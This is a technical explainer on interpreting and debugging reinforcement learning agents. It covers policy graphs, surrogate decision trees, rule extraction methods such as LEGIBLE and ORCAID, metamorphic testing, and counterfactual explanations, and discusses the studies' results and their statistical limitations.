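A decision tree or linear model fitted to an agent's actions doesn't show where those actions lead. For example, if an agent keeps moving back and forth between two rooms, the model might have two rules, one for each room, that each look sensible on their own.

A policy graph also records what the agent's actions lead to. The developer writes a list of true-or-false descriptions, called predicates, such as "the pole is falling to the left". States for which the same predicates hold share a node. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Intention-aware policy graphs* that the graph needs the probability that the agent takes each action in a node and the probability that the action leads to each other node. The developer can estimate both by counting over recorded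 episodes. The developer can then look up what the agent usually does in a situation, when it takes a given action, and why it didn't take another one. To answer the last question, the program finds similar nodes in which the agent does take the other action and lists the predicates that differ.

The explanation depends heavily on the predicates. Software can generate them by fitting a decision tree and using its thresholds, but Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that a label such as "sugar high" explains little if the cut-off is arbitrary. Handwritten predicates are readable but may leave out something the agent relies on.

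Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, found a way to detect such omissions. They built a new agent that looks up its current node in the graph and takes the original agent's most frequent action there, and then compared the behaviour of the two. Their first graph, for DQN agents balancing a pole on a cart, used ten predicates from earlier work. The explanations it produced were readable, but the rebuilt agent often dropped the pole or ran off the track. Climent and colleagues suspected that the predicates had no way to describe a pole that leans but is held steady by the moving cart. They added two for this case, and the rebuilt agent worked. (Read literally, the new predicates apply only when the pole's angular velocity is exactly zero, so the code presumably allows some tolerance.)

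They then repeated the test on 105 agents with different amounts of training. The original agents kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in 79% of runs, and the rebuilt ones in 78%. Similar success rates could come from different strategies, so they also tried a mixed agent that took each action from either the network or the graph, chosen at random. It succeeded in 73% of runs. When they replaced the graph's actions with random ones, success fell below 6%, so the mixed agent's success can't be explained just by the network correcting for bad actions from the graph.

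Individual runs matched less well. When the original and rebuilt agents faced the same random scenarios, the correlation between how much each moved the cart was only 0.26. The graph is therefore better evidence of an agent's general strategy than of why it failed in a particular episode.

For agents trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps, the rebuilt versions did better than the originals. Engelhardt and colleagues often saw the same with their trees. This helps anyone who wants to replace the network, but a copy that outperforms the agent probably leaves out some of the mistakes that a developer is looking for.

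Another kind of tree shows what an agent might do from a single starting state. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, simulate the agent many times from that state and group the simulations by the actions taken. Each node is an action, with its probability and expected return, and each path down the tree is a possible sequence of actions. If an agent fails from one known starting state, such a tree can show the step at which the failing runs diverge from the others, but not which input caused the difference.

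### From pixels to named objects

A tree fitted to raw pixels would be useless to a reader, because the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, were among the researchers who turned the pixels into objects before fitting a tree. Their program treats the most common colour in a frame as background and joins touching pixels of the same colour into a sprite, which is a single game object such as a ball. It records each sprite's position and calculates its velocity from the change in position since the previous frame. Sieusahai and Guzdial then fitted trees that predicted the actions of a DQN-type agent from the sprites in 13 games.

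The method detected objects crudely. In *Breakout*, where the ball and paddle have the same colour, it treated a ball touching the paddle as a third object. In *Boxing*, the moving fists kept producing new sprites, and the copy predicted the agent's actions poorly.

To test whether the agents relied on the same objects as the copies, Sieusahai and Guzdial altered the sprites that mattered most to a copy and gave the altered state to the agent. The agent changed its action 72% of the time on average, from 41% in *Asterix* to 95% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because an agent might change its action after almost any large alteration, and they did not test the effect of altering sprites that the copy ignored. They also used a collection of 100 trees for this test, which nobody could read, instead of the single tree.

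Developers can now often skip the image processing. Kohler and colleagues, for example, used versions of Atari games that supply the objects directly. But a copy that receives a list of objects can only reveal how the agent uses the objects on that list. The Pong tree by Bastani and colleagues has inputs only for the ball and the paddle, while the agent it copies received the whole screen as input. If that agent had relied on the displayed score, as the Amidar agent did, the tree could not have shown it.

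Fitting the tree to the activations inside the agent's network instead makes the tree hard to interpret. The copy may be very accurate, because the activations contain whatever the agent uses, but from a test such as "unit 37 is above 0.4" the developer can't tell what in the game would push unit 37 over that level, or which hand-crafted feature to correct. Comparing agents is also difficult, because unit 37 will usually do something else in a network trained with another seed.

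### TripleTree

An ordinary surrogate tree groups together states in which the agent takes the same action, even if it is about to succeed in one and crash in another. Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, choose splits by three criteria together. A good split separates states with different actions, with different values, and with different changes from one step to the next. Its score is

$$\theta_A \frac{\Delta_A}{I_A} + \theta_V \frac{\Delta_V}{I_V} + \theta_D \frac{\Delta_D}{I_D}$$

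Here each $\Delta$ is how much the split reduces the variation in actions, values or changes. Each $I$ is the corresponding variation in the whole dataset, used to put the three reductions on the same scale. The developer sets the weights $\theta$. If only $\theta_A$ is above zero, the tree is an ordinary surrogate. Each leaf also stores the probability of moving to each other leaf, so the tree can serve as a policy graph whose nodes the developer didn't have to define.

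In a simple driving task, Bewley and Lawry compared specialised trees with trees that gave equal weight to predicting actions, changes and values. The equally weighted trees eventually predicted actions and changes about as well as the specialised ones, but predicted values less well.

The method estimates values by adding up recorded rewards instead of using the agent's own estimates. For the agent trained on clipped rewards, a developer who records the environment's rewards would see a low value at the start, even though the agent's own estimate there is close to the highest possible.

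Bewley and Lawry's most useful result for debugging comes from LunarLander, where they took the highest-scoring agent from a public collection, recorded 100,000 steps and fitted a tree with 450 leaves. The task is symmetric, but the agent did better when it approached from the left. From the right it took a wider path and sometimes missed the landing zone, then had to shuffle along the ground to it. It also tended to overshoot when correcting a tilt to the right, but not to the left. The agent's high average return didn't reflect these flaws. Bewley and Lawry don't trace the cause of the asymmetry, which could be the training data, the algorithm or the seed.

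A tree with 450 leaves is too large to read from top to bottom. Bewley and Lawry found the asymmetry by plotting the leaves' predictions on maps of the landing area.

### How large a tree can a person read?

The 769-node Pong tree has 385 leaves. Bastani and colleagues limited it to 16 levels, so anyone can trace a single decision in at most 16 comparisons. Understanding the whole policy, however, means reading 385 rules, one for each leaf. Their tree for a simulated running robot has 9,757 nodes.

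Kohler and colleagues measure these two kinds of effort separately, without human readers. They first rewrite each policy as a plain Python program with every operation written out, because otherwise a fast library function could make a complicated model look simple. They then use the time the program takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

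They applied this to about 40,000 copies of trained agents, including linear models, ordinary and oblique trees, and very small neural networks. Trees were faster than networks because each decision uses only one path through the tree, but a network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type of model had the best balance of return and readability in every task, with a small network best in LunarLander and a tree best in Pong. In Seaquest, which has 180 inputs, no copy reached the target score.

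Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. But measurements in seconds and bytes don't show whether the inputs mean anything to the reader. Renaming "distance to the pit" as "unit 37" would not change the running time. A developer looking for a fault may also care less about reproducing the agent's calculations than about noticing a strange one, which is easier in a tree of named quantities than in a compact network.

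A large tree doesn't always mean a complicated agent. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees, though smaller than DAgger's, do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. The choice of inputs can also make a tree larger than necessary. An agent that always goes to the nearer of two treasures follows a simple rule, but a tree that can test only one distance at a time needs many splits to approximate it. If the developer adds the difference between the distances as an input, one split is enough.

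Cutting a tree down until it is readable can make it a poor copy of the agent. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that when a tree approximates an agent badly, the tree's policy also performs badly, and proposes training a tree policy from the start. However, this produces a different agent from the one being diagnosed. It may be better to keep the large tree and read only the branches that lead to the puzzling behaviour.

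### What to look for in a tree

Before interpreting a tree, it helps to fit it several times on different episodes. Engelhardt and colleagues found that their oblique trees varied so much with the random seed that they fitted ten each time and kept the best. A split near the top that recurs across the trees is more likely to reflect the agent's behavior than one that appears in only one of them.

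A developer can start by checking whether the tree omits an input that ought to matter. If the chest was always on the right during training, a tree copied from the corridor agent will contain no test for the chest's side. But a tree may also omit an input that the agent uses, either because the tree is too small to include it or because a second input carries the same information and CART needs only one of them. To check whether the agent uses the missing input, the developer can change it and see whether the agent itself acts differently.

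Sometimes the copy lacks an input that the agent has. For example, the agent may use earlier frames while the tree gets only the current one. Some leaves will then contain records with several different actions, however deep the tree grows. Sieusahai and Guzdial had to add the previous action to their inputs for games in which the environment sometimes repeated it. A policy that samples its actions at random also produces mixed leaves, so the action probabilities are worth recording too.

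The developer should next check any thresholds that look odd. Tree-fitting software usually places a threshold midway between two recorded values. If the agent jumped when a pit was 1 or 2 metres away and walked when it was 8 metres away, the tree will switch at 5 metres, although no record covers the distances between 2 and 8 metres. The developer should test the agent at those distances before trying to explain the threshold. If the tests confirm the threshold and it still makes no sense in the game, it may match something in the code, such as a limit at which the program cuts off a sensor reading.

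Finally, the developer can run new episodes and count how many states reach each leaf. Some branches will never be used. Many of these are harmless and come from DAgger's early rounds, when inaccurate copies reached states that the agent avoids. They still show what the agent would do in those states, which could matter if the environment changes. An unused emergency branch is more worrying if emergencies should be common, because the input that signals them may be stuck at one value.

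Any of these oddities may exist only in the copy. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree from a network that played a simplified Pong, and the tree played perfectly in testing. A verification program then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle wavered and could miss the ball. The original network didn't have this fault. Replaying that starting position with the network would have shown this to a developer who had spotted the bad branch, before they searched the training code for a cause.

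## Extracting decision rules and testing where they fail to generalise

A decision tree gives an action for every state, including states where it copies the agent badly. A set of decision rules can leave those states out, because the developer can keep only the rules that match the agent well. The developer then has no explanation for states that no rule covers.

Rules can also describe what an agent avoids, whereas a decision tree fitted to its actions covers only what it chose. *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning* (Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci, 2026) gives examples from the maze game Pac-Man. A positive rule might be that the agent goes south if there is food to the south, and a negative rule might be that it avoids going south if a ghost is nearby in that direction. When a ghost is nearby to the south, the agent may go north, east or west, depending on the walls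 and food, so a tree could need several branches to describe what one negative rule covers.

### Accuracy and coverage

A rule's coverage is the share of recorded states in which its conditions hold. Its accuracy is the share of those states in which the agent does what the rule predicts. Suppose a developer has 1,000 records of a Pac-Man agent, which went north in 250 of them, and considers two rules for going north:

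| Conditions | Records that meet them | Agent went north | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pellet to the north | 300 | 200 | 30% | 67% |
| Pellet to the north, ghost to the west, no wall to the north | 50 | 46 | 5% | 92% |

The broad rule gives a better overview of the agent, but the narrow rule is easier to test because it has only four exceptions and a developer can replay them all.

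A rule's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how common the action is. The agent did something other than go north in 750 of the 1,000 records, so a rule predicting that it will not go north would be right about 75% of the time even if its conditions were arbitrary. Weighted relative accuracy is one measure that allows for this. It multiplies the rule's coverage by the difference between its accuracy and the action's share of all records. The broad rule scores $0.30 \times (0.67 - 0.25) = 0.125$ and the narrow one $0.05 \times (0.92 - 0.25) = 0.034$. Ranking by this score therefore favours the broad rule, whereas a 90% accuracy threshold would keep only the narrow one.

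Neither measure reflects how much a rule's mistakes harm performance. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) used weighted relative accuracy to extract ten rules from an agent playing a Mario game. Seven of the ten rules made Mario jump, which is usually the best action, but Mario also has to move right to finish a level, and the rules performed badly. Coppens and colleagues then collected the states in which a rule's action differed from the agent's and used them to split that rule into more specific ones. Over 50 episodes, the refined rules scored about as well as the agent.

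They also shortened the rules by treating any action with at least 90% of the top action's probability as equally good. In a grid where going up and going right are both optimal in most cells, this reduced an agent's policy to two rules: go right until the edge, then go up. A person could follow those rules to reach the goal, but the agent itself may zigzag. A developer investigating odd behaviour should turn this option off, because it can remove that behaviour from the explanation.

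The order of rules can matter too. Each Mario rule applies only if no earlier rule does, so interpreting the eighth requires reading the first seven. The next method produces rules that can each be read alone.

### Mining rules with LEGIBLE

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a method that extracts rules from a trained agent, extends them to situations that should be equivalent, and checks whether the agent gets more reward when it has to follow them. The paper tests LEGIBLE on DQN agents in six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks, with five training runs for each. The Pac-Man agents used 69 or 117 hand-crafted features, such as whether there is a wall to the north and the direction of the nearest pellet.

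Tappler and colleagues run the agent for 600 episodes, record its states and actions, and divide each numerical feature into ten ranges. They then use LIME, a feature attribution method, to estimate which features matter. LIME makes many variations of a state, runs the policy on them, and fits a simple model to the results. The model's weights show how strongly each feature pushes the agent towards or away from an action. They add up these weights over a sample of states.

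The rules themselves come from RIPPER, a rule-learning algorithm from 1995. It builds a rule by adding one condition at a time. If $p_0$ of the $n_0$ records that meet the current conditions show the action in question, and a further condition would leave $p_1$ out of $n_1$, the gain from adding it is

$$p_1\left(\log_2\frac{p_1}{n_1} - \log_2\frac{p_0}{n_0}\right)$$

In the example above, the condition "pellet to the north" narrows the data from 1,000 records, 250 of which are northward moves, to 300 records, 200 of which are northward moves, for a gain of 283. If "no wall to the north" left 600 records with 245 northward moves, its gain would be 173, so RIPPER would start with the pellet. LEGIBLE multiplies each gain by the feature's LIME weight, so it would start with the wall if the wall's weight were twice the pellet's.

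The weighting helps exclude features that coincide with an action but do not influence it. It also introduces LIME's errors into the rules. LIME varies features separately, so it can run the policy on impossible states, such as one where the nearest pellet is both north and east.

RIPPER prunes each finished rule, sets aside the records it covers, and looks for the next one. Tappler and colleagues run it separately to learn rules for when the agent takes each action and when it avoids it. For avoidance, they contrast the states in which an action had the lowest Q-value with those in which the agent took it. This definition is loose, because one action will have the lowest value even when all of them are about equally good.

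Finally, they discard rules with accuracy below 90% or coverage below 1%. The coverage limit could remove a rule about a rare emergency, so a developer investigating such emergencies should lower the limit.

### Turning a rule by 90 degrees

Nobody can list the right action for every state in Pac-Man, and software testers often face the same problem with other programs. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an article on testing language models, T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed a way round it in 1998, called metamorphic testing. The tester states how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing policies, defines such a metamorphic relation for a program $P$ and inputs $x$ and $y$ as

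$$r_i(x, y) \Rightarrow r_o(P(x), P(y))$$

If the inputs are related by $r_i$, the outputs must be related by $r_o$. For example, a program that computes factorials should return $n+1$ times as much for $n+1$ as for $n$, and a tester can check this without knowing either factorial. Passing doesn't prove that a program is correct, because one that always returned 0 would also pass.

In Pac-Man, turning the whole scene by 90 degrees should turn the best action with it. One rule that Tappler and colleagues mined was that the agent avoids going north if there is a wall to the north. Repeated clockwise turns produce three more:

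| Turn | Action to avoid | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| None (the mined rule) | North | Wall to the north |
| 90° | East | Wall to the east |
| 180° | South | Wall to the south |
| 270° | West | Wall to the west |

When a developer rotates a rule, every direction in it has to turn by the same amount. In another mined rule, the agent goes north if the nearest pellet is to the north, a particular ghost is to the west, and there is no wall to the north or west. After a quarter turn clockwise, the agent should go east if the pellet is to the east, the ghost is to the north, and there is no wall to the east or north. If the developer forgot to turn the ghost, the new rule would describe a different situation, in which going east might be a mistake.

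Tappler and colleagues delete any conditions on map coordinates before rotating a rule. This avoids rotating the maze, but a rule that the agent follows in only one corner will then apply everywhere.

LEGIBLE makes the agent follow rotated versions of the extracted rules and measures its return. An ordinary metamorphic test would rotate a state and check whether the agent's action rotated too, which could show that the agent was inconsistent but not which of the two actions was better. Tappler and colleagues describe LEGIBLE as the first use of metamorphic testing in reinforcement learning, though *Gimitest* cites three earlier applications to policies, from 2022 and 2023.

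### What happens when the agent has to follow the rules

LEGIBLE tests each mined rule and its rotated versions as one set. If the positive rules that apply in a state agree on one action, the agent must take it. Otherwise, LEGIBLE blocks every action that an avoidance rule forbids, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value. Tappler and colleagues ran 250 episodes per rule set in Pac-Man and 100 in the driving tasks. They counted a weakness whenever the average return with the rules enforced was significantly higher than the agent's own (p < 0.05).

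They compared this with two random baselines. One forced or blocked random actions in about 3% of states. The other used random rules with the same lengths, the same mix of positive and negative rules and the same feature values as the mined ones. The table shows the share of tests that exposed a weakness:

| Task | Random actions | Random rules | Extended rules | Rule sets per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
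| Pac-Man, small | 0% | 1% | 13% | 105 |
| Small, no capsules | 1% | 3% | 11% | 85 |
| Medium | 1% | 4% | 8% | 118 |
| Medium, no capsules | 1% | 0% | 9% | 110 |
| Original | 0% | 0% | 16% | 122 |
| Original, no capsules | 2% | 3% | 14% | 109 |
| Highway | 2% | 14% | 5% | 91 |
| Highway-fast | 7% | 20% | 12% | 120 |
| Merging | 9% | 24% | 16% | 110 |
| Intersection | 6% | 0% | 12% | 21 |
| Roundabout | 1% | 6% | 11% | 34 |

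In Pac-Man, extended rules exposed far more weaknesses than either baseline, but random rules did better in three of the five driving tasks. Tappler and colleagues suggest that the symmetries they assumed for driving may not quite hold, or that the agents generalise well and have other faults. The first explanation is plausible for merging, because traffic joins a motorway from one side, so swapping left and right changes the task.

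Random rules are less useful for diagnosis, even where they expose more weaknesses, because they show that the agent could do better but not what it failed to learn. When an extended rule helps, by contrast, the developer knows which rule it came from and which symmetry produced it.

Forcing the agent to follow rotated versions of the rule "avoid north if there is a wall and no food to the north" raised its return in the small and original Pac-Man levels. In the original level, the rules mined for other directions had extra conditions. In one, the agent avoided going west into a wall when, among other things, the nearest pellet was to the south. The agent had apparently learned to avoid walls to the north in general, but other walls only in particular circumstances.

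The improvement may instead have come from the mined rule itself, which each set includes. A rule with 90% accuracy has exceptions, and the return may have risen because the agent now followed the rule in those cases. If so, the agent hadn't failed to generalise to other directions. A developer can check by enforcing the mined rule alone and then each turned version alone.

Tappler and colleagues also combined the helpful sets, adding one at a time and keeping it if the return went up. They compared the result with agents that had trained for twice as long:

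| Task | Average return | With combined rules | With doubled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small | 1023.6 | 1268.9 | 1018.4 |
| Pac-Man, original | 1590.5 | 2013.6 | 1552.4 |
| Pac-Man, original, no capsules | 784.8 | 1194.8 | 796.4 |
| Highway-fast | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Merging | 23.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 777.2 | 499.0 |

Doubling the training made little difference in Pac-Man, which suggests that the agents weren't simply undertrained but doesn't identify the cause. The agent may seldom have met some walls during training because of the maze's layout, which a developer can check by counting how often each situation occurred in training. It may also have stopped exploring too early. In addition, the network has a separate input for the wall in each direction, and nothing in its design makes it treat the four alike.

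The comparison is also somewhat unfair to retraining, because the rules include information the agent never received, that directions are interchangeable. Training on rotated copies of the agent's experience would provide the same information and better test whether retraining can fix the fault.

### How many of the weaknesses are real?

At a significance threshold of 0.05, up to 5% of rule sets that make no difference would appear to help by luck. With about 100 rule sets per agent, this could account for about five of the roughly 14 weaknesses per agent in the small Pac-Man level. It could account for all the weaknesses in the highway task, where 5% of the sets passed the test.

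The random baselines can't be used to estimate how many of the mined rules passed only by luck. In Pac-Man, almost none of the random changes passed, but most of those changes probably made the agent worse, and a harmful change is much less likely to pass by luck than a neutral one. Many mined rules are likely to be neutral, because the agent already follows them nearly all the time.

The tests for one agent also share a baseline, the average return without rules. If that average is low by chance, every rule set will look better than it is. For about one agent in 15, the baseline will be at least 1.5 standard errors below its true value. At 1.5 standard errors, if all the averages are equally precise, around 20% of neutral rule sets will pass a one-sided test, or 10% a two-sided one. A developer could easily mistake the resulting cluster of apparent weaknesses for strong evidence.

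The simplest way to filter out rule sets that passed by chance is to rerun all the successful sets on new episodes, with a new baseline. Of 100 sets with no real effect, about five would pass the first test, and on average only 0.25 would pass both. A stricter threshold also works, but may reject sets with small real effects.

The larger improvements in return can't be due to luck. In the original Pac-Man level, the combined rules added 423 points, and the two averages have standard errors of 51.5 and 28.8. At the intersection, the rules added only 1.2, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.5, so that improvement may be noise. It may also be slightly inflated, because choosing rule sets that raise the average return favours those that did well by chance.

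### Why did the PPO agents run into ghosts?

Tappler and colleagues also used mined rules to compare DQN and PPO agents. When Pac-Man eats a capsule, the ghosts become scared for a while, and the agent earns 200 points for catching one. Touching a ghost that isn't scared costs 500 points and ends the episode. Both kinds of agent learned to fetch capsules and chase ghosts, but the PPO agents played recklessly and often ran into ghosts that weren't scared.

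The researchers then counted how often the mined rules mentioned ghosts at all, and how often they mentioned whether a ghost was scared or for how long:

| Level | Ghosts, DQN | Ghosts, PPO | Scared, DQN | Scared, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Medium | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Original | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Ghosts appear about equally often in the rules from the two kinds of agent, but PPO's rules include whether a ghost is scared far less often. This fits the recklessness well, because an agent that reacts to ghosts but not to whether they are scared will chase dangerous ones too. The explanation is also specific enough to suggest where to look next, unlike a learning curve.

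The comparison doesn't show that PPO caused the difference, because the agents also had different settings. The discount factor was 0.95 for DQN and 0.9 for PPO. Finishing a level earns 500 points, which 40 steps before the end are worth 64 to the DQN agent but only 7 to the PPO agent. The PPO agent therefore loses much less discounted reward by dying, and this alone could have made it take more risks. Its clipping limit was 0.5, which allows larger policy changes than the 0.2 in the earlier example, and it had no bonus for keeping its actions varied. Either setting could have helped it settle early on chasing every ghost.

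The rules for DQN and PPO aren't fully comparable either. For DQN, an avoided action is the one with the lowest Q-value. PPO has no Q-values, so Tappler and colleagues used the action with the lowest probability. When a PPO agent takes one action 97% of the time, the other four share the remaining 3%, and the least likely of them may not be the most dangerous. A DQN agent's avoidance rules may therefore include scared ghosts more often than a PPO agent's simply because Q-values reflect the 500-point penalty. Counting only positive rules would remove this difference.

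Each agent's rules also come from its own episodes instead of a shared set of states. If the PPO agents died early, they may have spent less time near scared ghosts, leaving RIPPER with fewer examples to learn from.

The gap is much clearer in the small level than in the original one, where scared ghosts seldom appear even in DQN's rules. Tappler and colleagues didn't confirm the diagnosis by making the PPO agents follow a rule about scared ghosts, and they note that enforcing rules doesn't work well for PPO. The diagnosis is a good hypothesis, which a developer could test by retraining PPO with DQN's discount factor before blaming the algorithm.

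### Rules for continuous actions

LEGIBLE needs a short list of actions, so it can't describe a robot that sets the exact force on each joint. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) replaces the action in each rule with a formula. It gives two rules for a version of MountainCar with continuous acceleration, in which the position $x$ and velocity $v$ are scaled from 0 to 1. In one region of the state space, the acceleration is $0.8x + 0.4$. Everywhere else, it is $0.6x - 0.5v - 0.9$. The first formula is always positive and the second always negative, so the car accelerates right under the first rule and left under the second. A developer can focus on the boundary between the regions, where the acceleration changes direction.

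ORCAID finds the regions by fitting an oblique tree, which splits states using weighted sums of the inputs. Each leaf has a linear formula for each action. Recorded episodes contain many near-identical states, so the method groups the states into clusters, adds a little noise to the cluster centres, and records what the agent would do in those states. It merges neighbouring regions when one formula fits both nearly as well as two separate ones. It then refines the rules with a loop like DAgger's, adding only states where the rules' actions differ strongly from the agent's. Unlike LEGIBLE's rules, the finished set covers every state and has no avoidance rules.

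Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine control tasks. They compared it with ordinary decision trees and with Cubist, an older method whose rules also contain linear formulas but test only one input per condition. The table gives the share of the agent's return that each copy kept and, in brackets, its size, which roughly counts the conditions and coefficients a reader would have to go through:

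| Task | ORCAID | Decision tree | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 98% (24) | 99% (185) | 97% (49) |
| Inverted double pendulum | 103% (146) | 5% (4,147) | 69% (1,595) |
| Swimmer | 90% (62) | 95% (2,384) | 101% (2,761) |
| Half Cheetah | 78% (3,215) | 47% (6,032) | 85% (7,500) |

ORCAID's rules were smaller than Cubist's in all nine tasks, though Cubist kept more of the return in four. For Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, even ORCAID's rules are far too long to read. On the double pendulum, the ORCAID and Cubist copies matched the agent's actions equally closely on average, yet one balanced the pendulum much better, presumably because small errors quickly add up in that task. Six language models generally rated ORCAID's rules as easier to understand than the alternatives, but no people took part, so it is unclear whether the rules would help developers find faults faster.

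Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also adapted LEGIBLE's search for weaknesses. They mirrored the region where a rule applies, left its formula unchanged, and made the agent follow the mirrored rule. They used a statistical test designed for comparing many alternatives with one baseline, and ran 1,500 episodes for the baseline and 500 for each set of mirrored rules. This deals with most of the false-positive problem in the earlier work. In Reacher, a robot-arm task, no mirrored set from ORCAID or a decision tree passed the test in any run, which suggests that false positives were rare.

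In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the search eventually found an improvement for every agent, of up to 5.8%. Decision trees found improvements just as consistently but needed more levels. On the double pendulum, Cubist exposed weaknesses in more runs than ORCAID, so a more compact copy isn't always better at finding them.

It is less clear that these improvements reveal a symmetry the agent failed to learn. Swimmer is a chain of three links that propels itself through a fluid. In the paper's example, the mirrored region has the opposite angle at one joint, while everything else stays the same. A true reflection of the swimmer would reverse every angle and turning speed, its sideways velocity, and the forces at both joints. Using the same formula in the mirrored region also doesn't reverse the forces if the formula contains a constant. For example, $2x - 1.4$ gives 0.6 at $x = 1$ and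 −3.4 at $x = -1$, where a mirrored action would be −0.6.

An improvement still shows that the agent acted suboptimally somewhere in the mirrored region. To find out whether it missed the symmetry, the developer can reflect the whole state, run the agent on both versions, and check whether the forces reverse.

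## Asking what would have changed the agent's action

Trees and rules summarise many states at once. When a developer is puzzled by one decision, it can be simpler to change something about that state, run the agent again and see whether its action changes. This tests the agent directly, so a surrogate's errors can't affect the result.

Suppose a driving agent brakes on an empty road. The developer can remove a shadow from the scene and check whether the agent still brakes. If it doesn't, its action depended on the shadow. The developer can also leave the scene unchanged, make the agent drive on, and check whether it hits anything. If the agent drives on safely, it didn't need to brake.

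The altered scene is a counterfactual state. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, define this as a minimally changed version of a state $s$ in which the policy $\pi$ chooses a different action. If $d$ measures how far apart two states are, the closest one is

$$s^* = \arg\min_{s'} d(s, s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(s') \neq \pi(s)$$

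A developer interested in a particular action $a'$ can require $\pi(s') = a'$ instead. Counterfactual states can reveal that an agent ignores an input it needs, reacts to one that should be irrelevant, or switches actions at an odd threshold. They don't show whether the original action was good.

Driving on is a counterfactual outcome. After the forced action $a'$, the policy takes over again, and the expected difference in return is

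$$Q^\pi(s, a') - Q^\pi(s, a)$$

If this is positive in the environment's own rewards, the agent made a mistake. The comparison doesn't reveal which input led to the mistake.

The cause of an agent's action may lie outside the state. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the usual definition of a counterfactual explanation, which comes from work on classifiers, is too narrow for agents because their actions also depend on goals and plans. Actions can also depend on the discount factor used in training. A developer can see its effects by changing the state, but has to retrain the agent with a different discount factor to confirm that it is the cause.

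### Moving the treasure

In the treasure grid, the short-sighted agent (discount factor 0.3) and the clipped agent both took the small treasure one step away instead of the one worth 10 four steps away. Now the developer moves the large treasure to two steps away and leaves the small one where it is:

| Agent | Value of small treasure | Value of large treasure | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 9.90 | Large |
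| Short-sighted | 1 | 3 | Large |
| Clipped rewards | 1 | 0.99 | Small |
| Both faults | 1 | 0.30 | Small |

This change distinguishes two agents that looked identical. If the agent switches to the large treasure, the developer can check the discount factor; otherwise, they can check how the training code processes rewards.

An agent with both faults behaves like an agent with only the clipping fault, however the treasures are arranged, because both prefer the nearer treasure. To check for the other fault, the developer has to remove the clipping, retrain the agent, and repeat the original test with the large treasure four steps away.

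An agent that never found the large treasure in training would probably also take the small one. To check for this, the developer can put the large treasure one step away and the small one two steps away. The clipped agent will take the large treasure because it is nearer, whereas an agent that never found it in training may walk past it.

The clipped agent's preference in the table depends on a difference of only 0.01, so a small error in its value estimates could reverse it. No layout gives a clearer result, because the short-sighted agent chooses the large treasure only if it is at most one step further away than the small one, and at that distance the clipped agent is always nearly indifferent. The developer should therefore repeat the test in several positions and with agents from several seeds.

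The calculation also assumes that the treasures' positions varied during training and that the agent can observe them. If the large treasure was always four steps away, the new layout is unlike any the agent saw in training. Its action will then depend on how its network generalises, and the table won't predict it.

### Forcing a different action

A counterfactual outcome can distinguish the same two faults. Suppose the treasures lie in opposite directions. The developer restores the original layout and forces each agent to take one step towards the large treasure, which leaves the small treasure two steps away and the large one three. The short-sighted agent now values the small treasure at 0.3 and the large one at 0.9, so it carries on and collects 10. The clipped agent values them at 0.99 and 0.98, so it turns round and collects 1.

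For the clipped agent, this result could mislead a developer into thinking that heading for the large treasure gains nothing. In fact, the agent undid the forced step, and it collects 10 if the developer forces all four steps. It also helps to check a DQN agent's value estimates along the way. Just before the last step, the short-sighted agent should predict a return of 10, which is what it gets. The clipped agent should predict 1 even though it also gets 10, and that gap points to the rewards used in training.

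Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) automated this kind of comparison in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. At every step of an episode, their program makes the agent take its second-best action, lets the policy continue for a few more steps, then reloads the simulator and resumes the real episode. Users see the two paths side by side. In a motorway simulation, the paths were seven steps long. Shorter paths may end before the effect of the changed action is visible, but the result depends more on later events as the paths get longer.

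To find the moments most worth showing, the program compares the states $k$ steps after the chosen action $p$ and the alternative $q$:

$$|V(s^p_{k}) - V(s^q_{k})|$$

Because $V$ is the agent's own value estimate, this ranking has the same drawback as VIPER's weights. Amitai and colleagues designed the method for laypeople, who understood agents' preferences best when they also saw each action's value broken down by type of reward. A developer would do better to choose the alternative action themselves than to rely on the agent's second choice.

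With continuous actions, there is no useful second-best action, because some other action will always be almost identical to the best. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, instead look for a whole sequence of actions that starts from the same state, earns more reward, and differs as little as possible from the original. They measure the difference as

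$$D = \sum_t \frac{|a_t - a'_t|}{|a_t| + \delta}$$

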